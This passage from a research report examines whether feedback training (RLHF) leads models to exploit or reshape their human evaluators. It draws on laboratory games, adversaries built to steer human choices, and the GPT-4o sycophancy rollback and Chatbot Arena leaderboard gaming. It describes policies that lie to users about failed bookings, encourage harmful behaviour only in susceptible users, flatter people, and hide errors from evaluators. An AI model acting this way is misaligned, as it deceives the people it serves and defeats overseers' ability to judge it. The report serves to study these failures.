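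The practice texts worked best, but they raised accuracy only to 55%, and the gain was not statistically significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately. They had a larger effect on how people judged. In a sample of explanations, the share of reasons about content rather than style or other matters rose from 25% to 50%. Confidence also grew more than accuracy, with the share of confident judgements rising from about 50% to 65%.

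The studies used different models, texts and tasks, so the gap between 55% and 93% doesn't measure how much long experience helps. Russell and colleagues didn't assign people at random to use language models, so the frequent users may have been better readers to begin with. They also didn't follow anyone over time, so their study doesn't show how many examples it takes to become an expert.

Neither study trained a model against its readers. The guidebook came closest, but the model could not learn from the readers' verdicts, whereas a policy in feedback training can learn from many thousands of scores. Recognising AI text is also a different skill from rating it. Raters already know that a model wrote the answers and need to judge which is better.

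Raters can fail at this even when the check is easy. Bai and colleagues told their raters that lying isn't helpful, yet the raters often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. Clicking the links would have exposed the problem, but a rater who never clicks can read any number of these answers without learning that the links are broken.

### Moving towards the model

Experience with a model can also change what people consider good enough. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine professionals using a tool for evaluating a language model's outputs. Most were checking whether the model had correctly extracted names and other entities from 100 tweets. They marked outputs as good or bad and wrote criteria for a good output.

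Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they went, which the researchers call *criteria drift*. They wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of mistakes, and they reinterpreted existing ones to fit what the model was doing. Two at first rejected any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but later wanted to accept outputs in which most entities were proper nouns. One participant twice reported giving a bad mark just to be consistent with earlier marks.

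These changes happened in sessions of about an hour, and fatigue could matter even in that time. The tool had a button labelled "I'm Tired", and some participants stopped after ten marks while others went on for up to ten minutes.

Relaxing a standard is sometimes an improvement, because people may discover that their first rule was unreasonable, but it can also hide a loss. Suppose the evaluator in the two-check game comes to count a missed flaw in the reasoning as 1 point instead of 3, and the policy's gain falls by the same amount. At the new equilibrium, each side chooses each of its two actions half the time. The average loss falls from 0.75 points to 0.5 by the new standard but rises to 1 by the old one. An evaluator who looked only at current scores would think the policy had improved.

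Whole populations seem to take longer to change. Yakura and colleagues also studied 737,083 hours of unscripted podcasts, and a revised version of their paper includes data up to April 2026. They compared the use of each word ChatGPT favours with a baseline, a combination of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" was 44% above its baseline 13 to 18 months after the release. It peaked around mid-2024, then fell to 15% below the baseline. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, found a similar rise in words such as "significant" in conference papers and talks.

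People may have started to avoid "delve" once they associated it with chatbots. But OpenAI had also changed its models to use the word less, so people saw it less often. We therefore can't tell from the reversal how much people changed on their own. Other words that ChatGPT favours, including "boast" and "meticulous", remained more common than before. These results are also about how people speak, and someone who picks up a model's words won't necessarily rate its answers higher.

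When people adopt a model's vocabulary, though, it becomes a less reliable clue, which can make the model's text harder to recognise. Russell and colleagues' experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, more than any other clue. It also misled them. When they wrongly flagged a human article, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because the writer had used words such as "delve" or "crucial".

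### When the policy can change what people want

In the two-check game, the evaluator's behaviour changes but the penalty for each missed flaw stays the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies cases where an AI system can change the person's standards too. In the paper, $\theta$ stands for everything about a person that affects their judgements, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward $R_\theta$ for an action depends on $\theta$, and the action can change $\theta$.

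Carroll and colleagues give an example in which a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He would at first rate them at −100 points, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates them at +100. If the system maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, the total is zero after two steps and positive after three. In general, if changing a person loses $C$ points once and then gains $g$ extra points per step, the system comes out ahead after more than $C/g$ further steps. They also prove a related result for cases where a person has two possible states of mind and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change, causing the change is always optimal for a system that plans far enough ahead.

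Planning less far ahead doesn't solve the problem, because clickbait brings immediate clicks and a system that ignores the future won't account for the trust it loses later.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an AI system that can influence people's preferences and find a flaw in each. One is to judge everything by the person's initial preferences, but this can keep people from changing their minds for good reasons. Regularly retraining the reward model may not help, because someone whose preferences the system has locked in may express the same preferences again. A stricter objective requires the system to do at least as well as inaction according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. In some cases, only a system that does nothing meets this requirement.

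Ordinary RLHF has been compared to judging by the person's final state of mind. Raters choose between answers after reading them, so an answer can score higher by persuading the rater, for example through flattery or an authoritative tone. This is an argument about incentives and doesn't show how often trained policies influence people this way. Standard training also rewards each answer separately, so the policy isn't rewarded for gradually changing a rater's standards over several weeks. Standards could still drift as a side effect, as they did in Shankar and colleagues' study. If they drift toward the policy's standards, an evaluator who adapts quickly will only adopt those standards sooner.

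### Putting figures into the turn-taking formula

In the turn-taking formula, an exploit is open for a fraction $t/(s+t)$ of the time, where $s$ is the time the policy takes to find an exploit and $t$ is the time the evaluator takes to close it. None of the studies above measured either time, but we can use the three clocks to choose some values to try.

For the policy, five hours is Cursor's interval between versions. One week is the interval between batches of ratings at Anthropic and Meta. It may be more realistic for exploits that work on people, because the reward model may first have to learn the weakness from new ratings. Half a year is an assumption for exploits that are hard to find.

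For the evaluator to adapt in one week, raters would have to notice the exploit at once and mark it down in the next batch. Five weeks would give them an extra month to notice it. Eighteen months is roughly how long "delve" kept spreading before its use began to fall, although the people involved were not rating models.

| | Policy finds an exploit in 5 hours | Policy finds an exploit in 1 week | Policy finds an exploit in 26 weeks |
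|---|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator closes it in 1 week** | 97% | 50% | 4% |
| **Evaluator closes it in 5 weeks** | 99% | 83% | 16% |
| **Evaluator closes it in 78 weeks** | Over 99.9% | 99% | 75% |

The results range from 4% to nearly 100%, so the known figures aren't enough to determine how often exploits are open in practice. The five-hour column is probably too pessimistic, since most new versions of a model won't contain a new exploit. The table is also based on the assumption that the evaluator eventually closes each exploit, which won't happen if raters come to like the exploit.

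The evaluator's closing time matters most because, if exploits eventually run out, it alone determines the total time they stay open. It is also the figure we know least about. The dates of Anthropic's and Meta's batches show when ratings arrived, but not how long raters took to start marking down something they used to reward. A developer could estimate this from its own records by finding when an exploit first became common and when raters began to penalize it.

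## What happens when people play repeatedly against learning machines?

In a laboratory game, researchers can choose how fast a machine learns and what it optimises, then measure how people respond. The games are much simpler than rating answers, since each player just picks a number or one of a few options. In most of the games, a formula gives both players' payoffs, so researchers can work out the equilibria in advance and compare people's play with them.

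### When the machine reacts faster

In 2025, *Scientific Reports* published the experiments of Chasnov and colleagues, who had recruited 60 people online, 20 for each of three experiments. Each person moved a cursor sideways to make a bar on the screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on the cursor's position $h$ and on a number $m$, which the machine chose and the person could not see. The machine had a cost of its own to reduce. The person's cost $c_H$ and the machine's cost $c_M$ were

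$$c_H = \tfrac{1}{2}h^2 + \tfrac{7}{30}m^2 - \tfrac{1}{3}hm + \tfrac{2}{15}h - \tfrac{22}{75}m + \tfrac{12}{125}, \qquad c_M = \tfrac{1}{2}m^2 + h^2 - hm.$$

The ideal outcome for the person is $h = 0.1$ and $m = 0.7$, while the ideal for the machine is zero for both.

In the simplest experiment, the machine kept adjusting $m$ in whichever direction lowered its own cost. Each person played 14 trials of 40 seconds, two at each of seven adaptation rates. At a rate of 0, the machine stayed at $m = -0.2$. At a rate of 1, it jumped straight to its best response, $m = h$.

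If the machine stays at −0.2, the person does best at $h = -0.2$, the Nash equilibrium, where their cost is 0.144. If the machine instantly copies $h$, the person's cost becomes $0.4h^2 - 0.16h + 0.096$, which is lowest at $h = 0.2$. The person is then a Stackelberg leader with a cost of 0.08. The machine's cost is 0.02 either way.

As the machine's adaptation rate rose, people's choices moved from the Nash equilibrium to the human-led equilibrium. At a rate of 0, their choices differed significantly from the human-led equilibrium but not from the Nash equilibrium, and at a rate of 1 they differed significantly from the Nash equilibrium but not from the human-led one. *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (2024) also reports that the machine's rate affects where play ends up.

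The people in this experiment led without planning to. They only had to find the position where the bar was shortest, and the machine reacted so quickly that the bar's length already reflected its reaction. The result at a rate of 0 is less informative, because the researchers had fixed the machine at its Nash value. It shows that people can find a best response to a fixed number when they can see their cost change from moment to moment.

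### Teaching a machine to give way

People can also take the lead on purpose. In *Rage Against the Machines* (Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues, 2008), 681 people, most of them playing over the internet, each ran a firm that competed with a computer for 40 rounds. In each round, both firms chose how many units to produce. The price was 109 minus total output (but never below zero), and each unit cost 1 to make. At the Nash equilibrium, both firms produce 36 units and earn 1,296 per round. A Stackelberg leader produces 54 units and earns 1,458, while the follower produces 27 and earns 729.

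The people knew that a computer ran the other firm, but not which of five learning rules it followed:

- *Best response* produced the quantity that would have earned the most against the person's last choice.
- *Fictitious play* did the same against the whole record of the person's choices.
- *Trial and error* kept changing its quantity in the same direction while its profit rose, and turned round when its profit fell.
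- *Reinforcement learning* favoured quantities that had earned it a lot so far.
- *Imitation* copied whichever firm had earned more in the previous round.

The researchers added some randomness to the computers' choices so that people could not simply read off the rule.

The easiest way to exploit the best-response computer was to keep production high throughout the game. One person produced 55 units in all 40 rounds, and the computer soon cut its production to about 27. About a fifth of first-time players facing this computer produced at least 50 units in nearly every round, as did about a third of repeat players.

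Another person found a better strategy, a cycle of 108, 70, 54 and 42 units. The table shows how this cycle works against a best-response computer without the added randomness.

| Person produces | Computer produces | Person earns | Computer earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 33 | −108 | −33 |
| 70 | 0 | 2,660 | 0 |
| 54 | 19 | 1,890 | 665 |
| 42 | 27 | 1,638 | 1,053 |

The person loses 108 points by producing 108 units, but the computer's best response is to produce nothing in the next round. The person could then earn 2,916 points by producing 54 units. Producing 70 earns a little less, but it makes the computer produce only 19 units in the round after, instead of 27. The cycle earns the person an average of 1,520 points per round, more than a Stackelberg leader gets, while the computer averages about 421. The best possible cycle (108, 68, 54, 41) earns only 2 points more. The person's comments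 on two of the games were "tried to trick him" and "tricked him".

This is strategic teaching, but few people found such an elaborate strategy. First-time players earned slightly less than the Nash profit on average against the best-response, fictitious-play and trial-and-error rules. When Dürsch and colleagues call these rules exploitable, they mainly mean that people earned substantially more than the computer. Some of that lead came from people lowering the computer's profit rather than raising their own. With practice, people's average profits rose above the Nash level against best response and fictitious play.

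The researchers also simulated a player who knew the computer's next move and played a best response to it, ignoring the effect on later rounds. Repeat players did better than this simulated player when the computer used best response, trial and error or reinforcement learning. Influencing the computer's later moves was therefore worth more than predicting its next move perfectly.

Imitation was the only rule that people couldn't exploit. Both firms get the same price, so the one that produces more earns more as long as the price is above the cost of a unit. Suppose a person and an imitator each run a firm that produces 36 units, and the person raises production to 54. The person earns 972 in that round and the imitator 648. The imitator then copies the 54 units, the price falls to 1, and neither firm earns anything. If the person goes back to 36 units, the imitator earns 972 and the person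 648, which erases the person's earlier lead.

Imitators avoided exploitation but still did badly. So did the people playing against them, who earned less than half of what they earned against best response, fictitious play or trial and error. A human evaluator could not use imitation directly as a defence, because the policy's moves are different from the evaluator's and can't be copied. But the comparison shows that a best responder is easy to exploit because it gives way whenever its opponent is aggressive. Giving way has the highest immediate payoff.

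The reinforcement learner is the closest of the five to a policy trained on ratings. Nine of the ten highest scores came from games against it, but those scores depended on luck. The best player averaged 2,117 points per round because the computer happened to get stuck producing about ten units. On average, people earned less than the Nash profit against it. Random exploration makes a learner hard to predict and may also make it hard to teach.

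### How many rounds people need

Some people spot a simple weakness fairly quickly, but many never do. In *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement* (Sundvall and Dyson, 2022), 40 people played rock-paper-scissors against computers in four blocks of 90 rounds. In two blocks, the computer switched 70% of the time to the option that its last choice would have beaten, for instance from rock to scissors. Otherwise it chose at random.

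Someone who knew the rule could have won 80% of these rounds (the 70% that followed the rule and a third of the rest). The participants won 49.4%. In a second experiment, with 40 other people and a different rule, they won 47.4%. Guessing wins a third of rounds, so people got about a third of the extra wins that knowing the rule would have given them. In the first experiment, 17 people did significantly better than chance in both blocks, 15 in only one and 8 in neither. In the second, 10 people did not do significantly better than chance in either block. So after 180 rounds against a predictable opponent, a fifth to a quarter of the participants had shown no clear sign of learning to exploit it.

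People also learned least from their losses. Across the two experiments, they chose the best response in 60% of rounds after a win, 50% after a draw and 43% after a loss. If evaluators are similar, they may learn less from a flaw they miss than from one they catch, even when someone tells them about the one they missed.

In the other two blocks the computer played at random, and people's choices were also close to random when averaged over the group. This is encouraging for an evaluator who has to keep checks unpredictable, as in the two-check game. But most individuals showed a detectable habit, such as switching after a win. Only 7 to 11 of the 40 people in any block showed none. Some of these apparent habits must be chance findings, because the researchers ran many tests on each person. The computer also did not exploit them.

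An opponent that tries to exploit people's departures from equilibrium may not gain much if it has to learn during the game. Dürsch and colleagues describe an experiment by Shachat and Swarthout in which computers learned while playing two-action games against people. Like the two-check game, these games have a single mixed equilibrium. The computers responded to people's departures from it, but too weakly to earn significantly more.

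Learning algorithms can also need more rounds than people will play. In *Learning in Repeated Games*, Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues (2014) write that people can reasonably be expected to play at most 100 rounds. They compared eight learning algorithms in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do better if both cooperate but each is tempted not to. Only three of the eight settled into a pattern within 100 rounds of play against a copy of themselves, and two of these settled on never cooperating, which earned them less than choosing at random. The other five needed hundreds or thousands of rounds.

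S++, the only one of the algorithms that learned to cooperate within 100 rounds, starts with a set of ready-made strategies, some for leading and some for following, and learns which to use. The researchers had 58 people, nearly all graduate students and postdocs, play four games of at least 50 rounds against each other and against algorithms, without knowing which opponents were human. Against people, S++ did about as well as people did. Against another copy of S++ or an older learning algorithm, it generally did better than people did. *Cooperating with machines* tested a related algorithm in five games and found that it could establish cooperation with people too. All of these games reward compromise, so the results offer little evidence about exploits.

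### Machines that learn how people respond

A fast machine that only reduces its current cost can leave the person better off, as in the cursor game. Chasnov and colleagues therefore used the same game in two experiments to test machines that take people's responses into account. In both, the machine chose a policy, a rule that set $m$ for every cursor position $h$, and changed it between trials.

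One of the machines estimated how people respond. It shifted its policy by a constant, measured how far people moved the cursor in reply, and then adopted whatever policy would be best if people kept responding in the same way. But people responded differently to the new policy. After ten rounds of estimating and adjusting, play had moved towards an equilibrium where each side is right about how the other responds. The change was statistically significant in the players' policies, though not in the positions they chose. At this equilibrium, the person's cost is about 0.06, compared with 0.08 at the human-led equilibrium. The machine's cost doubles from 0.02 to about 0.04, even though it estimated people's responses accurately.

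The other machine used policies of the form $m = Lh$ and tried two slightly different values of $L$ in successive 20-second trials. It then compared its costs in the two trials and moved $L$ toward the value with the lower cost. Those costs already reflected how the person had responded, so the machine didn't have to estimate people's responses.

The best value for the machine is $L = 5/11$. Moving the cursor to the right directly raises the person's cost, through the term $\frac{2}{15}h$. It also raises $m$, which lowers the person's cost through the term $-\frac{22}{75}m$. At $L = 5/11$ these effects cancel. The remaining terms in $h$ grow with $h^2$, so the bar is shortest at $h = 0$, where the machine's cost is zero.

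The machine started at $L = 1$, its best response to each separate position, and had ten pairs of trials to improve, less than seven minutes of play. By the end, its costs were not significantly above zero, although its values of $L$ still differed from 5/11. People were still making the bar as short as they could, but the machine now controlled where it was shortest. At the machine's optimum, the person's cost is 0.096. This is a fifth higher than at the human-led equilibrium, which results when the machine is fast but short-sighted, but still lower than the 0.144 of the Nash equilibrium.

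Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built machines to steer people. Training such an adversary directly on people would have taken too long, so they fitted a small neural network to records of human play to predict a person's next choice from everything that had happened so far. They then trained the adversary against this simulated person, in one task for up to 900,000 training steps, and tested it on real people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.

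In the simplest task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and sometimes won a cent. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. Its goal was to make people prefer one target square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the session. The researchers fitted the simulated person to data from 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others, who chose the target square 70% of the time instead of the expected 50%.

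The adversary did this through timing. It first rewarded the target square often enough for people to settle on it, then less often, because people kept choosing it. Meanwhile, it assigned the other square's rewards to rounds when the person was unlikely to choose that square. People saw only the result of the square they had chosen, so they did not see most of these rewards. If someone tried the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often.

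In another task, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only when the rare symbols appeared among 350 trials, and it received no information about the person's performance. The researchers fitted their model to 770 people and tested the adversary on 139. It moved the rare symbols towards the end, when people's attention slips, but spaced them out so that people would not become alert again. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

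The last task was a ten-round investment game. In each round, a person received 20 units and could invest any part of them. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to pay back. After fitting a model to 232 people, the researchers trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and tested it on 209 people. It repaid generously at first, which encouraged people to invest more, then cut repayments sharply and paid nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary to equalize the two sides' earnings, and it narrowed the gap in a test on 155 people. The method can benefit people or exploit them, depending on the goal the researchers set.

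The adversaries needed a model of people specifically. In the task with two squares, the researchers also trained an adversary against a standard learning algorithm. It steered that algorithm to the target about 73% of the time, but steered the simulated person there only 58% of the time.

These adversaries had finished training before play began and only reacted to events, so they did not succeed by adapting faster than people. The machine that adjusted $L$ did learn during play, but it made only one adjustment every two trials. People gained, however, against a machine that adjusted $m$ almost instantly and a computer that recalculated its best response every round. In these games, people lost to machines that had learned how people would end up behaving, even if those machines learned slowly or had stopped learning, but could beat a fast learner that considered only its immediate payoff.

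### From numbers to answers

Dezfouli and colleagues trained their adversary with a method similar to RLHF. In both methods, researchers fit a model to human choices, train a machine against that model because people are too slow to train against directly, and then test or use the machine with real people. The adversary did somewhat worse on real people than on simulated ones (70% against 76%), as might happen with a policy that has partly learned the reward model's errors.

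But the simulated person in these experiments changed with every round, whereas standard feedback training scores each answer separately. Standard training therefore doesn't reward a policy for building up raters' trust and exploiting it later, as the adversary in the investment game did. Training could reward that strategy if it ran over long conversations and the reward depended on the user's later reactions.

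Players in the laboratory also had far better information than raters do. People in the cursor game saw their cost change continuously, and people in the market game saw both firms' profits after every round. Raters seldom find out how good an answer was, so they may not make the accurate best responses that gave people the lead in the cursor game. The two-square task is closer to rating in this respect, because people saw only the results of their own choices. The adversary put rewards in the square people weren't choosing, much as a policy in the two-check game ends up with flaws in whatever the evaluator doesn't check.

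Strategic teaching would also be harder for a rater. In the market game, one person provided all of the computer's experience, but a single rater supplies only a small part of the data that trains a policy. If one of a hundred raters marked down an exploit to discourage it, the reward model would mostly reflect the other ninety-nine. A company can coordinate its raters through guidelines, so it is better placed than any one rater to act as the player who looks ahead.

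How people are paid also affects how they play. Dürsch and colleagues found that people in the laboratory produced 42 units on average when their pay depended on profit, and 48 when they got a flat fee and competed only for a place in a ranking. Raters paid a fixed rate have neither incentive, so they may think less about the game than either group did.

An answer in words has many more features than a cursor position, which gives a policy more ways to influence people but also makes their responses harder to model. These experiments can't show which effect would be larger. They also lasted minutes rather than months, and the people Dezfouli and colleagues tested had no chance to learn what the adversary was doing. Experience might have helped them, as it helped repeat players in the market game. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that when the adversary fails to produce the intended behaviour,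 researchers could refit the model to the new data and retrain the adversary, repeating this until it succeeds. They expect this to converge in many cases but did not try it. Repeated rounds of feedback training follow the same procedure, with raters who may have changed between rounds.

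## What has feedback training done to human judgement so far?

In the laboratory games, people chose numbers or squares rather than judging answers. The best controlled evidence for language models comes from Wen and colleagues, who measured how well people could judge a model's answers before and after training the model on an automatic stand-in for human ratings.

### The same raters, a better-trained policy

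Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, evaluated question answering, and ten engineering and computer science students evaluated programming. In question answering, evaluators received a passage of about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words), a question and two possible answers. The model picked an answer and argued for it, and the evaluator had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In programming, evaluators had ten minutes per program. Each task had 250 questions. Both groups had passed a trial round that removed careless raters, and both earned more for correct judgements.

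The researchers trained the question-answering model with two rewards. One came from a reward model trained on people's judgements of arguments in this task, and the other from a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots. In programming, the reward depended only on the two simplest tests for each problem.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgements, before and after training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training |
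|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Question answering, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more answers after training, but the models were correct hardly more often than before. After training with the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. The last column includes only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so changes in the model's accuracy don't affect it.

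Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more mistakes after the model was trained, so a few gullible people could not have produced this result. They weren't trying less hard either, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The programming result is the least certain statistically, because only ten people took part.

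Training made the models' errors harder for evaluators to detect. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes argued for one answer and then switched to the other. After training, it argued for one answer throughout, and the evidence it invented was more relevant and more convincing. The trained programming model made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Its wrong programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one case, the original model's program passed 58.1% of the full set of tests, while the trained model's passed only 32.6%. The evaluator spotted the missing condition in the first program because its structure was clear, but accepted the second after it passed three tests.

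The evaluators' tests were new to the policy but simple, like the two tests it had trained on, so an exploit of the automatic score also worked on people.

To check whether the reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness and had people judge the answers to 160 of the questions. This time correctness rose, and the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose much less than before. Approval rose only slightly or fell. In question answering, the training had not rewarded the model for good explanations, and evaluators often said they were unsure. In programming, evaluators' confidence became a better guide to whether a program worked.

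In the study by Wen and colleagues, training made the model's answers harder to judge but did not change the evaluators, although the paper describes its main result as a weakening of people's ability to evaluate. Evaluators saw each question only once and didn't know which version of the model had written an answer, so they had little chance to learn that a well-placed statistic was now a warning sign, or to become more suspicious of the trained model. In the two-check game, this corresponds to an evaluator who always checks the same thing and a policy that has learned to neglect the other.

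The experiment also used small models, with about seven billion parameters each, so these effects may be larger or smaller in current models.

### Learning which users to mislead

Companies can also train on ratings from ordinary users, which cost nothing to collect. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a policy might learn from these ratings. Other language models played the users, because experimenting on real people would have been risky. In each round, the simulated users talked to the latest policy and marked conversations as good or bad, and training then made the well-rated behaviour more common.

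The policy started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to behave safely, but it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In one setting, a user asked it to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the policy learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to question whether the trip was a good idea. In another setting, users with problems such as addiction wanted encouragement to give in, and the policy learned to provide it.

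Because real users would not all reward such encouragement, Williams and colleagues made only some of the users susceptible. A short background text hinted that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the policy learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and to give everyone else sound advice.

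An average over all users would hardly reveal this. Suppose a model always behaves badly with 2% of users and never with the rest. A tester who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing no bad behaviour. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often didn't reveal the problem either. When Williams and colleagues mixed safety training into each round, the models scored better on safety tests but kept much of the harmful behaviour. Using another language model to remove bad conversations from the training data helped more, though in some settings the policy then learned subtler forms of manipulation.

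These users, like Wen and colleagues' evaluators, never learned. A real person who arrived at the airport without a ticket would stop trusting the chatbot's confirmations. Susceptible users were also easier to identify than they would be in most real conversations. The experiment shows what a policy can learn if some people reward harmful answers, but not how many people do.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

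Five months later, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

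OpenAI thought that several changes, including the new signal, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company called this an early assessment and published no measurements, so it isn't clear how much the users' ratings contributed to the problem.

OpenAI's automatic tests before the release showed no problem, and a small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests that OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The two groups of human evaluators therefore disagreed, and OpenAI sided with the users.

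The release began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. Late that night, it tried to reduce the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users had the old version back by Tuesday and paying users were due to get it later that day.

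The public was therefore exposed to the exploit for about five days. That is short by the standards of the turn-taking formula, but OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so the total exposure was still large.

Users were also well placed to notice the change in behaviour, because it was sudden and they could compare the new version with one they had used days before. If the same change had come in small steps over a year, people might have got used to each step, as some of Shankar and colleagues' participants did when they relaxed their criteria.

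Within days, OpenAI changed which evidence it trusted, though its account doesn't show that users had started to rate flattery lower. It replaced the policy directly, without waiting for new ratings to retrain it. The evaluator in the two-check game can't do that. Afterwards OpenAI added a check, in the game's terms, when it said that it would test for sycophancy before each release and let its staff's misgivings block a model even if users in trials liked it.

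### Moves and countermoves on Chatbot Arena

The exchange on Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, has lasted much longer. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The operators, originally the research group LMSYS and now a company called Arena, turn the votes into scores. As in the usual reward model, the gap between two models' scores determines the odds that a visitor will prefer one to the other. The votes can affect training because developers use the scores to choose between versions of a model and can train on conversations from the site.

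In August 2024, the operators made a correction for style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains that some small models ranked higher than their abilities seemed to justify. The operators added style to the formula for the scores. For length alone, the probability that model A beats model B becomes

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma z)}},$$

where $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the models' strengths apart from length. The number $z$ is a rescaled version of $(\ell_A-\ell_B)/(\ell_A+\ell_B)$, where $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths of the two answers. The coefficient $\gamma$ measures how much voters favour the longer answer. The full version has similar terms for headings, lists and bold text.

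Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031. After the correction, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and xAI's Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

LMSYS acknowledged that this method can't fully separate style from substance. An answer that explains its reasoning is often both longer and better, and the correction may then take away credit the answer deserves. The correction also changes only the ranking and leaves the votes as they were, so a reward model trained on those votes will still learn to favour length.

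Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected random comparisons from LMArena and found, as they report in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, that Meta was testing 27 anonymous model versions there in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. Meta then entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, which took second place. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, people soon noticed that the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers that had done well on the leaderboard.

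On 8 April, the operators said in a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025) that Meta should have made clearer that the experimental model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 comparisons involving that model, promised new rules and added the public version to the site. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that the public version placed below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

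Arena also extended its style correction to emoji and tone. It reported in its post on sentiment control that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. With the extended correction, the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 dropped in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose.

This looks like the two-check game. After the operators started to check length and formatting, models seemed to gain their advantage from tone, though nobody has shown that the first correction caused the second exploit. Developers may have made their models more cheerful because users liked it, and voters may have favoured cheerful answers all along.

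### Choosing the winner after the vote

A developer who tests many versions and releases the one with the most votes can adapt to voters without further training. Singh and colleagues tested how much this helps by entering the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them.

Arena replied, correctly, that the difference was within the margin of error, but a developer can take advantage of that error by testing many models and picking the one that scores best. The margins were about 20 points either way. If these are the usual 95% margins, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average. Arena's own estimate of the gain is lower, around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and it said the gain disappears as new visitors vote on the released model.

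Most of the advantage may come from real differences between versions rather than luck. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them. On the usual scale for such scores, voters would prefer the higher-scoring version in about 55% of comparisons between the two. The margins of error just overlap here too, so some of the gap may be chance, but new votes would not remove a real difference. Their simulations are less helpful because the results depend on how much they assumed the versions to differ. They report a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

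Arena argues that a leaderboard should help developers find their best model. That is right as long as votes reflect quality. If some of the 27 versions are merely more flattering or enthusiastic, one of those will tend to win.

Training on Chatbot Arena data may have a larger effect than choosing between versions. Singh and colleagues trained models on mixtures with different shares of this data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of difficult prompts from the site. The model's win rate rose from 23.5% with no Chatbot Arena data to 49.9% when the mixture was 70% Chatbot Arena data, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the result doesn't directly show that human voters would have preferred the model.

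Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several employees of Cohere, an AI company with models on the leaderboard, co-wrote the paper, and Arena works closely with the developers it ranks.

The rules have partly changed. Singh and colleagues had asked the operators to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a developer could test at once, for example to three. Under the rules of 30 April 2026, Arena marks scores from private testing as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. A developer who offers a model on the site before its public release must confirm in writing that the two are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. These rules reduce the benefit of luck and stop developers from ranking with one model and releasing another. But developers can still test several versions, see the results privately,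 and pick the one that appeals most to voters' weaknesses.

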